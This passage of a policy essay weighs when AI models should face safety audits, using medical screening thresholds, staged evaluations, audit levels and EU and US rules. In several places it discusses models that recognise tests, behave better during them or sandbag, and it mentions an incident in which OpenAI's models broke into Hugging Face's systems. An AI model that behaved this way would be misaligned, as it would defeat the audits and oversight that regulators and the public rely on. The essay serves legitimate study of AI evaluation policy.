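treatment threshold = [Sp × H − T] ÷ [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

An illustrative test has Se = 0.7, Sp = 0.9 and T = 0.1, with H = 1 and B = 10. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the values only show how the method works. The testing threshold is 0.2 ÷ 7.1, or about 2.8%, and the treatment threshold is 0.8 ÷ 3.9, or about 20.5%. The table applies the same values to 10,000 models.

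| Share of models that are dangerous | Do nothing | Test, then act on flags | Act on every model | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −1,290 | −8,900 | Do nothing |
| 10% | 0 | 5,100 | 1,000 | Test |
| 30% | 0 | 19,300 | 23,000 | Act on every model |

If 1% of 10,000 models were dangerous, the test would catch 70 dangerous models and flag 990 harmless ones. Such a high share of false alarms is the usual argument against scanning low-risk people. If 30% were dangerous, the test would spare 6,300 harmless models from safeguards but miss 900 dangerous ones, and missing those matters more.

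If B is 1,000 and everything else stays the same, testing is the best choice when between about 0.03% and 0.27% of models are dangerous. Above that range, it is better to act without a test. In a group where 1% of models are dangerous, a regulator should do nothing if B is 10 and put safeguards on every model if B is 1,000, without testing in either case. Higher stakes are therefore a reason to test models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, but also a reason to put safeguards on the others without waiting for tests.

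Without a test, acting breaks even when p equals H ÷ (H + B), so the risk at which people accept treatment implies a value for B. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a patient who would accept treatment at a 5% risk of disease, which means that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad for that patient as an unnecessary treatment. By the same arithmetic, the American rule of offering bone drugs at a 20% chance of a major fracture implies a B of about 4, and the alternative cutoff of a 3% chance of a hip fracture implies about 32. A B of 10 is therefore in the range of ordinary bone treatment. A B of 1,000 would justify safeguards on a model with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

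Böttcher and Felder also show that the range in which testing is worthwhile narrows as the test becomes more expensive or more harmful. With the illustrative values, the range disappears once T exceeds about 0.55. Raising B, however far, lifts that limit only to 0.6, because a regulator who fears a catastrophe can always put safeguards on every model and accept H for each harmless one. A burdensome test makes sense only if it can spare enough people an even more burdensome safeguard.

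### How an AI model differs from a patient

Each difference between patients and AI models changes one or more of these quantities. The next table shows the effect of making one change at a time to the illustrative values, starting with B at 10.

| Difference | New value | Testing pays between |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.8% and 20.5% |
| A dangerous model harms many outsiders | B = 1,000 | 0.03% and 0.27% |
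| Safeguards work only half the time | B = 5 | 5.6% and 33.3% |
| Many users share the cost of one audit | T = 0.001 | 1.4% and 23.1% |
| The test misses most dangerous models | Se = 0.22 | 8.7% and 9.2% |
| Safeguards do little lasting harm | H = 0.2 | 1.7% and 2.5% |
| Each audit teaches others something worth 0.2 | T = −0.1 after deducting the lessons | 0% and 25.6% |

**Harm to outsiders (B).** A woman who declines a bone scan mostly risks breaking her own hip, whereas a dangerous AI model can hurt people who never used it, possibly a great many. The developer and the public may therefore reach different answers from the same evidence. Suppose B is 1,000 for everyone affected, but only 10 for the developer because it would bear a hundredth of the damage. If the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the developer does best by doing nothing, while the public would be better off with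 safeguards and no test. A patient can reasonably set her own threshold, but a developer that does so also sets one for other people.

But B is easy to exaggerate. Bommasani and colleagues recommend counting only the marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what search engines and other earlier technologies already pose. Anthropic concluded after the June suspension that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. If that is right, B was close to zero in that case, however serious the flaws were.

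Double counting is another danger. *The threshold model revisited* shows that the classic method fails when the definition of a disease includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, because that outcome is then counted in both the probability and the benefit. For AI, a "dangerous model" could mean one that has a dangerous capability or one that will cause a disaster. If p is the chance that a model has the capability, B has to account for the chance that nobody ever misuses it. Suppose a disaster is a million times as bad as a needless safeguard, and one in 1,000 models with the capability would cause a disaster. B is then 1,000 rather than a million.

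Safeguards can also fail, which lowers B. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends the method to treatments that sometimes don't work. In the table, safeguards that work half the time raise both thresholds, since there is less to gain from finding a dangerous model. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can remove refusals and filters. Not releasing such a model would work better, but it would do much more harm if the model was harmless.

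**Cost per user (T).** A bone scan helps one patient, but an audit covers every copy of a model. If the $1.9 million biology trial had tested a single model, it would have cost 19 cents per user for a model with ten million users and $1,900 per user for a model with 1,000. Much of the case against scanning low-risk women rests on money and staff time. That part hardly applies to a model with millions of users, but it applies fully to a model with few.

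The argument about false alarms does carry over. On the illustrative values, even a free test does more harm than good when fewer than 1.4% of models are dangerous, because it flags too many harmless models for each dangerous one. Audits also go out of date within weeks, as Brundage and colleagues point out, whereas bone density changes slowly. A developer may therefore have to incur T many times over the life of a model.

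Nobody knows the prevalence (p) of serious hidden faults among AI models, and it may change with each generation. This makes it hard to tell whether a model falls above or below the thresholds, though it doesn't change the thresholds themselves.

Not knowing p is different from knowing that it is low. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that 0.5% or 10% of a group of models are dangerous. Because the value of each choice changes linearly with p, the regulator should decide as if the share were the average, 5.25%. That is within the range where testing is worthwhile, even though there is an even chance that testing will turn out to be a waste. By contrast, the doctor of a low-risk woman of 55 has good evidence that her risk over the next few years is small.

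**Models that recognise a test (Se).** The value of 0.22 in the table is roughly how often an AI auditor found planted faults in the hardest group of models. At that level, testing is rarely worthwhile because a regulator learns so little from the result. Errors on a bone scan come mostly from chance variation in positioning and measurement, so a second scan can catch them. But a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them may pass the second for the same reason it passed the first. The models best at recognising tests may also be among the most capable, in which case an auditor who finds 70% of dangerous models could still miss most of the danger.

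**Safeguards that developers can withdraw (H).** A developer can loosen a filter within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter, whereas a woman who has an unusual thigh bone fracture from a drug cannot undo it. This lowers H, which makes testing worthwhile at lower probabilities but lowers the treatment threshold much more, from 20.5% to 2.5%. If safeguards do little harm, a developer may as well apply them without testing. Once H falls below about 0.17, the illustrative test is never worthwhile.

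Some temporary restrictions do lasting harm. A researcher who cannot use a model for two months may lose a grant or a publication, and patients may wait longer for a treatment.

Doctors learn little about other patients from an ordinary bone scan. An AI audit may reveal a new kind of fault, or a better way to find an old one, that other developers can use. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors already consider what they might learn when choosing which models to audit. If the lessons are worth 0.2, the testing threshold falls to zero, and it can make sense to test a model that is almost certainly safe. But others will learn less from the fiftieth audit of similar small models than from the first, and developers often keep the results confidential.

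These changes partly cancel out. If a regulator raises B to 1,000 and also uses the lower values for T, Se and H, testing is worthwhile only when the risk is between about 1 in 10,500 and 1 in 4,400. Below that range the regulator should do nothing, and above it safeguards without a test are best. The case for withholding tests therefore carries over to a weak test of a dangerous model, but for the opposite reason. Doctors skip the scan because a low-risk woman probably needs no treatment, whereas the regulator would skip the audit because the model should have safeguards whatever the audit found.

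A practical objection to that conclusion is that a developer that has not tested its model may not know what to block, whereas a doctor who treats without a scan can prescribe a standard drug. A biology filter, for example, would not stop an agent from attacking strangers' computers. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the general point that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what doctors do. An audit can influence both whether a developer applies safeguards and which ones it chooses, but the formulas leave out the choice of safeguards.

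### The case for testing selectively

The best argument for testing only some models is that there are too few people to test them all. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, the evaluation group Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute over 100 technical staff. Demand is now rising sharply. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

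When auditors are scarce, auditing one model means not auditing another. Suppose there are enough models with a 10% chance of being dangerous to keep every auditor busy. Sending an auditor to a model with a 3% chance would then be a mistake, because the same auditor would catch more than three times as many dangerous models in the 10% group. This holds even though, on the illustrative values, auditing the 3% model would do a little good, since 3% is above the testing threshold of 2.8%. The shortage in effect raises that threshold to 10%.

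A clean result can also do harm. The formulas assume that a dangerous model that passes its test is no worse than an untested one, but a hospital or a bank might rely more on a certified model, and its developer might become less careful. Suppose this adds a harm of 5 for every dangerous model that passes, half what the developer would gain by catching it. With a sensitivity of 0.7, the testing threshold rises only from 2.8% to 3.6%. With a sensitivity of 0.22, testing is worse than doing nothing at every level of risk. Anyone who doubts that auditors can find hidden faults should therefore hesitate to recommend more audits of the same kind.

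False alarms lead developers to put costly safeguards on harmless systems. When 1% of models are dangerous, the illustrative test flags 14 harmless models for each dangerous one it finds. Developers can investigate a flag before acting on it, but that takes more of the auditors' time.

Nobody appears to have run a trial that shows audits reduce harm, whereas bone screening has been tested in three large trials. The evidence for audits is mostly about finding and fixing problems. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found problems before release that the developers then fixed. This is valuable, but it resembles finding low bone density and prescribing a drug. It does not show how much harm the fixes prevented, or whether the developers would have found the problems anyway.

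According to Mougan and colleagues, these doubts have some legal weight in the EU, where regulators may require an evaluation only if it is informative enough about the risk in question. They suggest that an evaluation should be realistic, able to detect meaningful differences between models, closely tied to the risk, and scientifically rigorous. Many tests that are too hard or too easy for current models would fail at least one of these criteria.

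Some politicians and commentators oppose compulsory testing for economic reasons. On 6 December, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He warned that Britain might lose access to these models, most of which come from the United States and China, if it acted alone. Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, reports warnings in the United States that regulation could hold back innovation, and concerns about competition with China.

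Reynolds's argument is about H, because British users would be worse off without a useful model. It is stronger for a medium-sized market than for the United States or the EU, which developers can less easily abandon. It also gives little reason to oppose tests that many countries agree to require, or that a developer has already done for another government.

### The case for testing every frontier model

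The main proposals for broad safety testing cover all AI models or developers near the frontier, whether or not a particular model has shown signs of danger. Their nearest equivalent in bone screening is the American advice to scan every woman aged 65 or older. Hardly anyone proposes a full safety audit for every AI system.

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed case for wide participation in audits. Many companies build their products on a few frontier models, so fixing one of them can make many products safer at once. Auditors who work with several developers can compare them, spread good methods and warn the makers of less capable models about problems they may meet later. If only some companies take part, the careful ones bear the costs while their rivals can make the same safety claims for less. Brundage and colleagues think the limited workforce could probably provide broad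 coverage at the lower levels of assurance, though not at the highest.

They also suggest that a developer that expects an outside audit may invest earlier in better safeguards. Bone screening has no equivalent, because expecting a scan does not strengthen bones. An audit can therefore do good even if it finds nothing, so counting the faults auditors find will understate the benefit of audits. The effect disappears if a developer knows it won't be audited. A rule that tested only models with obvious warning signs would lose much of the effect, while random selection could preserve it at lower cost than auditing every model. The same incentive could lead developers to train their models to pass particular tests.

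Another reason to test broadly is that training computation and the other risk indicators miss some dangerous models. Regulators also have the least experience with models near the frontier, because new models can do things that no earlier model could. Exempting a model from testing because its predecessors passed would therefore be risky.

Some developers support compulsory tests. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for national rules with independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company wants the rules to depend on a model's capabilities, so weaker models would face fewer duties. OpenAI can afford such tests more easily than a newcomer can. That doesn't make the tests unnecessary, but it is a reason to look carefully at the capability level where the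 rules would start.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills in Congress that would set up compulsory evaluations of advanced AI under a new regulator in the Commerce Department:

- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff.
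- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

All three would let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and several generations of models could come out in that time. If audits stay as weak as current evidence suggests they are, a law making them universal will not by itself make models much safer.

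The arguments for broad and selective testing mostly concern different models, so they conflict less than they seem to. Scarce auditors and low prior probabilities are good reasons not to audit a million small models, but much weaker reasons not to audit a few dozen frontier models, which have many users, unfamiliar abilities and developers that can pay. For frontier models, the hardest argument to answer is that audits can give false reassurance, since this argument gets stronger as models get better at recognising tests.

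### Who should have to prove their case?

When nobody has good evidence on a test, the decision to use it depends on who has to supply that evidence. The Canadian bone screening panel put that burden on those who wanted to screen men, while the American panel made no recommendation for or against it. AI policy has a similar difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen before they act.

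For rare disasters, more testing may not resolve the dilemma. Suppose a regulator wanted to be 95% confident that the share of dangerous models in a group was below the testing threshold before leaving the group untested. With the illustrative test and a B of 10, it would have to test about 150 randomly chosen models, investigate any alarms, and find no dangerous models. With a B of 1,000, it would have to test about 15,000. Epoch AI's list had only 33 models that probably exceeded the EU's computation threshold. There are too few frontier models to show by counting that extreme dangers are rare enough to ignore. No one can prove either that testing is unnecessary or that it prevents disasters.

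One response is to accept other kinds of evidence. Medicine often relies on randomised trials, but Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI science is too immature for that standard. They would also accept simulations, adversarial tests, theoretical reasoning and comparisons with other industries. They give the example of a nuclear weapon, since experts can predict that it would do enormous harm without setting one off. Such predictions work well when scientists understand how the danger arises. Predictions about whether a model will turn against its developers deserve less confidence, because researchers disagree about how that would happen and how likely it is.

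The medical comparison could put the burden of proof on either auditors or developers, depending on whether an AI model is more like a patient or a new drug. Doctors who propose to screen healthy people ask them to accept a test and perhaps a drug, so it seems fair that the doctors should first show a benefit. If a model is like the patient, auditors should do the same. But a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before doctors may prescribe it. A developer that releases a model to the public looks more like the drug company, because it creates the risk, profits from the release and knows most about the product.

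The comparison with drugs has limits too. A drug company can test its product on people like those who will take it, whereas an AI developer cannot run a trial to show that its model will not cause a catastrophe. If the law demanded such proof, the public might never get useful models. A more workable rule would require developers to show that they had done suitable tests and taken reasonable precautions.

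American proposals differ mainly on this question. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would put the burden on developers but would be less demanding than a licensing requirement.

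Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, explains that under the company's bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely credits the company with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but he expects the effect to depend on details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

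The break-even formula helps explain why the standard of proof matters. A judge who blocks a release only when disaster is more likely than not is in effect treating a wrongly blocked model as just as bad as the disaster. That would be hard to defend if the disaster would kill 50 people. A judge who thought the disaster 1,000 times as bad as a wrongly blocked model should block the release if the probability of disaster is about 0.1% or higher, but courts are not used to stopping a company over so small a risk.

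The precautionary principle binds EU regulators. Mougan and colleagues say it gives regulators a strong reason to keep evaluating a model until they are confident enough about its risk, while the duty to keep burdens proportionate is a reason to evaluate less. For frontier models, it seems right to put most of the burden on developers, who have the information and the money. For a small model with no obvious route to severe harm, the regulator should have to give a specific reason for demanding an expensive audit. Otherwise thousands of developers would have to disprove dangers that nobody has reason to suspect.

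### Is infectious disease a closer comparison?

Screening for infectious disease is closer to AI auditing in one important respect, because a person with an untreated infection can harm others. Blood services test every donation for HIV and hepatitis, even where few donors are infected, because an infected donation could harm the recipient. One donation may go to several people, and mistakenly throwing away a good unit is a small loss. In the formulas, B is high while H and T are low.

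The best example of the thresholds in use comes from tuberculosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a South African study that gave clinicians imaginary cases of patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. From the clinicians' choices and the accuracy of a standard test, the researchers calculated the range of probabilities of tuberculosis in which testing was worthwhile. The range was 8.2% to 97% for a stable hospital patient and 0.08% to 23% for an unstable one. When an unstable patient might have tuberculous meningitis, an infection around the brain that is often fatal, the choices implied treating without a test at any probability. The clinicians therefore lowered both thresholds when a miss would be worse, which is consistent with the formulas.

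Doctors do not lower their treatment thresholds as far as calculations recommend. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations show that treating for tuberculosis of the lungs becomes worthwhile when the probability of disease is about 2% to 3%, but most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death from an unnecessary drug than about a death from a disease they left untreated. In a Rwandan study, including cost and this regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. Officials who decide whether to restrict an AI model may be similarly reluctant to act on a low probability of harm, because the company will complain at once about a needless restriction, while nobody may ever notice a disaster that a restriction prevented.

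Infectious disease is the better guide to whose benefits and harms regulators should weigh, and to why they should not leave the choice entirely to the party being tested, but it is a poor guide to how well the testing will work. Screening every blood donation is practical because the tests are cheap and so accurate that screening for even a rare infection does not produce many false alarms. Laboratories can also measure that accuracy on samples whose status they know, and a virus does not change its behavior when it is being tested.

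## Can AI systems be tested in stages?

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the blood services' tests, but they can use a cheap, rough test to decide which models need an expensive one. They would then not have to fully audit every model or exempt every model that looks low-risk. Similarly, doctors following bone density guidelines estimate some patients' risk before ordering a scan.

Mougan and colleagues recommend testing in stages for the EU, where regulators must follow the principle of proportionality. An evaluation must be suitable (informative enough), necessary (no lighter test would reveal as much) and worth the burden it imposes. A long, intrusive test may be necessary because no other test would reveal the same information, but still be too burdensome for a developer whose model poses little risk. The regulator should then accept a lighter test that reveals less, and ask for further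 testing if the result is worrying.

### Three tests for finding software flaws

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with the danger of a criminal using an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in software whose code is public. They compare three existing tests.

HonestCyberEval shows the model the parts of the code where researchers have planted a flaw. The test takes few resources to set up and run. Attackers get no such help, so a model that cannot exploit a flaw even with these hints is unlikely to manage it in the real world. Success on the test is only a weak sign of danger, because the model might never have found the flaw without the hints.

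BountyBench more closely matches the conditions in which security experts work, and it covers more of the steps in an attack. It lets evaluators see where a model fails, but they have to set up several connected systems and pay for more computation. CyberGym tests models on the largest and most varied set of software flaws, which makes its results more reliable, but it appears to be the most expensive of the three.

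A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of higher risk. Mougan and colleagues call the example simplified, and none of the three tests covers every kind of cyberattack.

The easy test would save little work on today's leading models, because they would probably pass it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's evaluations and expert assessments could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. Evaluators can skip the easy test for such a model. The test would save the most work on weaker models, which are more numerous and more likely to fail it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, accordingly starts with evaluations that need few resources.

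Leading developers also test in stages. In 2025 OpenAI described a growing set of automated evaluations meant to be run often, alongside slower examinations by experts. Google DeepMind (2025) uses early-warning evaluations as part of a broader risk assessment, and in April 2026 it added lower capability levels to spot lesser risks sooner.

### What a first stage can miss

A first stage needs high sensitivity, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 models are dangerous, and the full evaluation has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Only models that the first stage flags go on to the full evaluation.

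| First stage | Full evaluations | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 700 | 300 | 900 |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 70% | 3,650 | 665 | 335 | 270 |
| Sensitivity 60%, specificity 90% | 1,500 | 420 | 580 | 90 |

The more sensitive first stage avoids almost two thirds of the full evaluations and misses only 35 of the 700 dangerous models that they would have caught. It wrongly flags 2,700 harmless models, but the full evaluation clears most of them. The less sensitive first stage avoids more full evaluations but misses 280 of the 700, and a better full evaluation could not catch these because it would never test them.

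If the two tests err independently, their combined sensitivity is the product of the separate ones:

combined sensitivity = first-stage sensitivity × full-evaluation sensitivity

The loss is smaller if both tests tend to miss the same models. A model that hides its abilities might pass both tests, so adding the first stage would do little extra damage, but the process would still miss that model.

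Hints such as those in HonestCyberEval improve sensitivity by making the task easier. They do not help if a model fails on purpose (sandbagging), because deliberate failure looks the same as inability.

Cheap tests are also worse at detecting harmful tendencies than abilities, because rare misbehaviour may appear only after many runs. A model that can't exploit software may still encourage a distressed teenager to harm himself, so failing a hacking test should rule out only the risk of hacking. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes three tiers of outside evaluation: automated simulations, expert red-teaming and monitoring after release. It warns that evaluators who organise tiers only by method can complete all the tests and still overlook users at particular stages of life.

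### Lighter and fuller evaluations in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice already combines lighter tests with a full assessment. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the trigger for a lighter test can be a date, an amount of training computation or a decision to give more people access. Worrying results should lead to a deeper assessment.

However, every model that the chapter covers needs the full assessment before release, even one with good results. The EU's real first stage is therefore the computation threshold, which misses some dangerous models.

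For the full evaluations, developers must try to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and must guard against sandbagging. Evaluators also need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks and methods. The lighter tests do not have to meet these standards, so developers can run them often. But they are also more likely to miss dangers, so a clean result should not reassure developers much.

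A developer does not need to bring in outside evaluators for a given risk if cheap benchmarks show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no new route to harm and know of no other difference that would make the model materially riskier. The benchmarks must still meet the full standards.

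The exemption makes sense if the reference model really is safe. That model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also qualify. A new model could therefore avoid outside evaluation because it resembles an old one that never had a full assessment under the Code. The Code reduces this weakness, but does not remove it, by requiring the developer to know the old model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

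### How deep should an outside audit go?

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. The costs they give are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
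| 2, moderate | Months or more | Some of the model's inner workings, safety records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Every model and decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

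The levels are a proposal, but Brundage and colleagues consider a few recent reviews early examples of level 1. They expected level 2 to become practical in the first half of 2026 if auditors and companies invested in shared methods and ways to protect secrets.

Using these levels as stages, with a deeper audit only for companies that fail a shallow one, would be a mistake. A level 1 audit relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors, and it can miss the abilities that are hardest to bring out. It is therefore least sensitive to well-hidden faults, which are the main reason for wanting a deeper audit. Brundage and colleagues instead want stakeholders to choose the level based on the risks and the company's incentives to cut corners. They recommend level 2 for the most advanced developers, whatever a level 1 audit finds.

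Whether more access is the best way to improve an audit depends on what the audit tests. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit, varying how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many questions the auditor could ask, and how large a program the auditor used to analyse the answers. More questions and more computation helped more than deeper access in measuring unfair treatment of two groups. Access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another. Seeing one internal layer was crucial for detecting lies by language models, and further layers mattered much less.

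This bears directly on the necessity test, because a regulator should not demand a company's secrets if a larger number of ordinary questions would reveal as much. The evidence is still thin, since two of the simulations used small programs that the researchers had trained themselves, and the third used four language models well behind today's best. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that the EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is, which leaves room for such choices.

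### Random audits of models that look safe

Staged testing cannot show how many dangerous models the first stage clears. To find out, evaluators have to run the full evaluation on a random sample of the models that stage clears.

In the example above, the sensitive first stage clears 6,350 models, of which 50 are dangerous. A random sample of 300 cleared models would contain about two dangerous ones. The less sensitive first stage clears 8,500, of which 400 are dangerous, and a sample of 300 would contain about 14. Evaluators could therefore use random audits to tell a good first stage from a bad one. The full evaluation would wrongly flag about 30 harmless models in either sample, so evaluators would have to investigate every flagged model before counting it as dangerous.

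Medicine has this kind of evidence. The US Preventive Services Task Force takes its figures for the prevalence of osteoporosis from a national health survey, which covers people whether or not a doctor thinks they need a scan. There appears to be no equivalent survey of AI models, and no regulator appears to audit supposedly low-risk models at random.

The closest rule in use is much narrower. Developers that follow the EU's Code must give the European Commission at least five randomly chosen examples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Officials can use these examples to check a developer's account of a test, but not to learn about models that nobody tested. Brundage and colleagues also propose random checks of company records and, at the highest level, unannounced inspections.

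*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes random selection for a different purpose, to check whether a company's researchers still understand work that AI has done for them. Auditors would pick some pieces of work at random to track trends, and others because of warning signs. Using both methods makes sense for auditing models too. If 10% of a group of models have a fault and the audit never misses it, 29 random audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If 1% have it, auditors need 299 audits for the same chance. Auditors can find rare faults faster by following warning signs, but a sample chosen that way cannot show how common the faults are.

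Cost is the main obstacle. Even at the lowest estimate for a level 1 audit, 300 audits would cost $90 million. Evaluators would need a cheaper method that was still sensitive enough to check the first stage. They would also have to decide which models to sample, because a random draw from Hugging Face would consist mostly of modified copies, many with few users. Sampling models in proportion to their use would reveal more about the public's exposure.

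A random audit burdens a developer whose model nobody suspects, while most of the benefit goes to regulators and other developers, so it would be fairer for the public to pay. Evaluators could also limit the burden by starting with downloadable models, which they can test without the developer's help.

### Investigation after an incident

A serious incident is a good reason to test a model in depth, much as a broken hip is a reason to examine a patient nobody would have screened. The incident raises the probability that the model has a fault and gives investigators something specific to look for.

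The EU's Code requires this of developers that follow it. If their model was involved in an incident, they must send an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. They must investigate the causes, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A serious incident or a near miss may also require a new risk assessment.

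However, the developer investigates itself, and outsiders may see little. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The breach did not trigger California's reporting rule, because the state defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

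Independent investigation therefore happens, but largely on the developer's terms. The proposed FRONTIER Act in Congress would add national standards for incident reporting and independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

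Waiting for incidents is a poor substitute for testing if the first one could be catastrophic. It works better for frequent, limited harms and for near misses, which let investigators find a fault before it does serious damage.

### When to test again

Bone density changes slowly enough for doctors to schedule repeat scans years ahead. The US Preventive Services Task Force reports that repeating a scan after four to eight years does not make fracture predictions more accurate. It took almost 17 years for 10% of women with normal bone density to develop osteoporosis, compared with about five years for 10% of those with T-scores between −1.50 and −1.99. The first result therefore helps doctors decide how long to wait before the next scan.

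A developer can change an AI system in an afternoon by updating the model, relaxing a filter or adding a tool such as a web browser. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and warn that a seemingly modest change can make a system much easier to misuse, even if the model itself stays the same. A system that has not changed may not need another audit for a long time, so systems should be retested when they change rather than on a fixed schedule.

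The EU's Code mostly works this way. Developers must update their risk assessment if a model's abilities, tendencies, tools or uses change materially, and must finish the new assessment before they put a deliberate change on the market. They must also update it if better test methods cast doubt on the earlier results, even if the model hasn't changed. Developers must also submit an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for models that have not changed.

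Such rules require someone to decide which changes matter. Amazon has promised to re-evaluate its models before major updates that could meaningfully improve their abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company no credit for how often it tests, because the promise sets no fixed interval or amount of added computation for retesting. The criticism is fair because small updates can add up. If a developer retested only when a single update raised a model's score by 10% or more, twenty updates of 5% each would make the score about 2.7 times as high without a new test. Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one would prevent this.

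A rule based on added computation would not be enough on its own, because giving a model a new tool requires no training, and OpenAI notes that it can sometimes improve its models without a major training run. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the schedule on what auditors are checking. They would review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, each release or serious incident when it happens, and fast-changing settings continuously, using software. Certificates would lapse or drop to a lower level when an important condition changed, much as aviation certificates can need amending after an organisation changes. The EU already requires updated assessments, but automatic lapsing is only a proposal for AI, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count.

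Changes are hardest to track in downloadable models, because users can fine-tune them (train them further on their own data) without telling the developer. A regulator would therefore have to look for widely used altered copies itself or include them in random audits.
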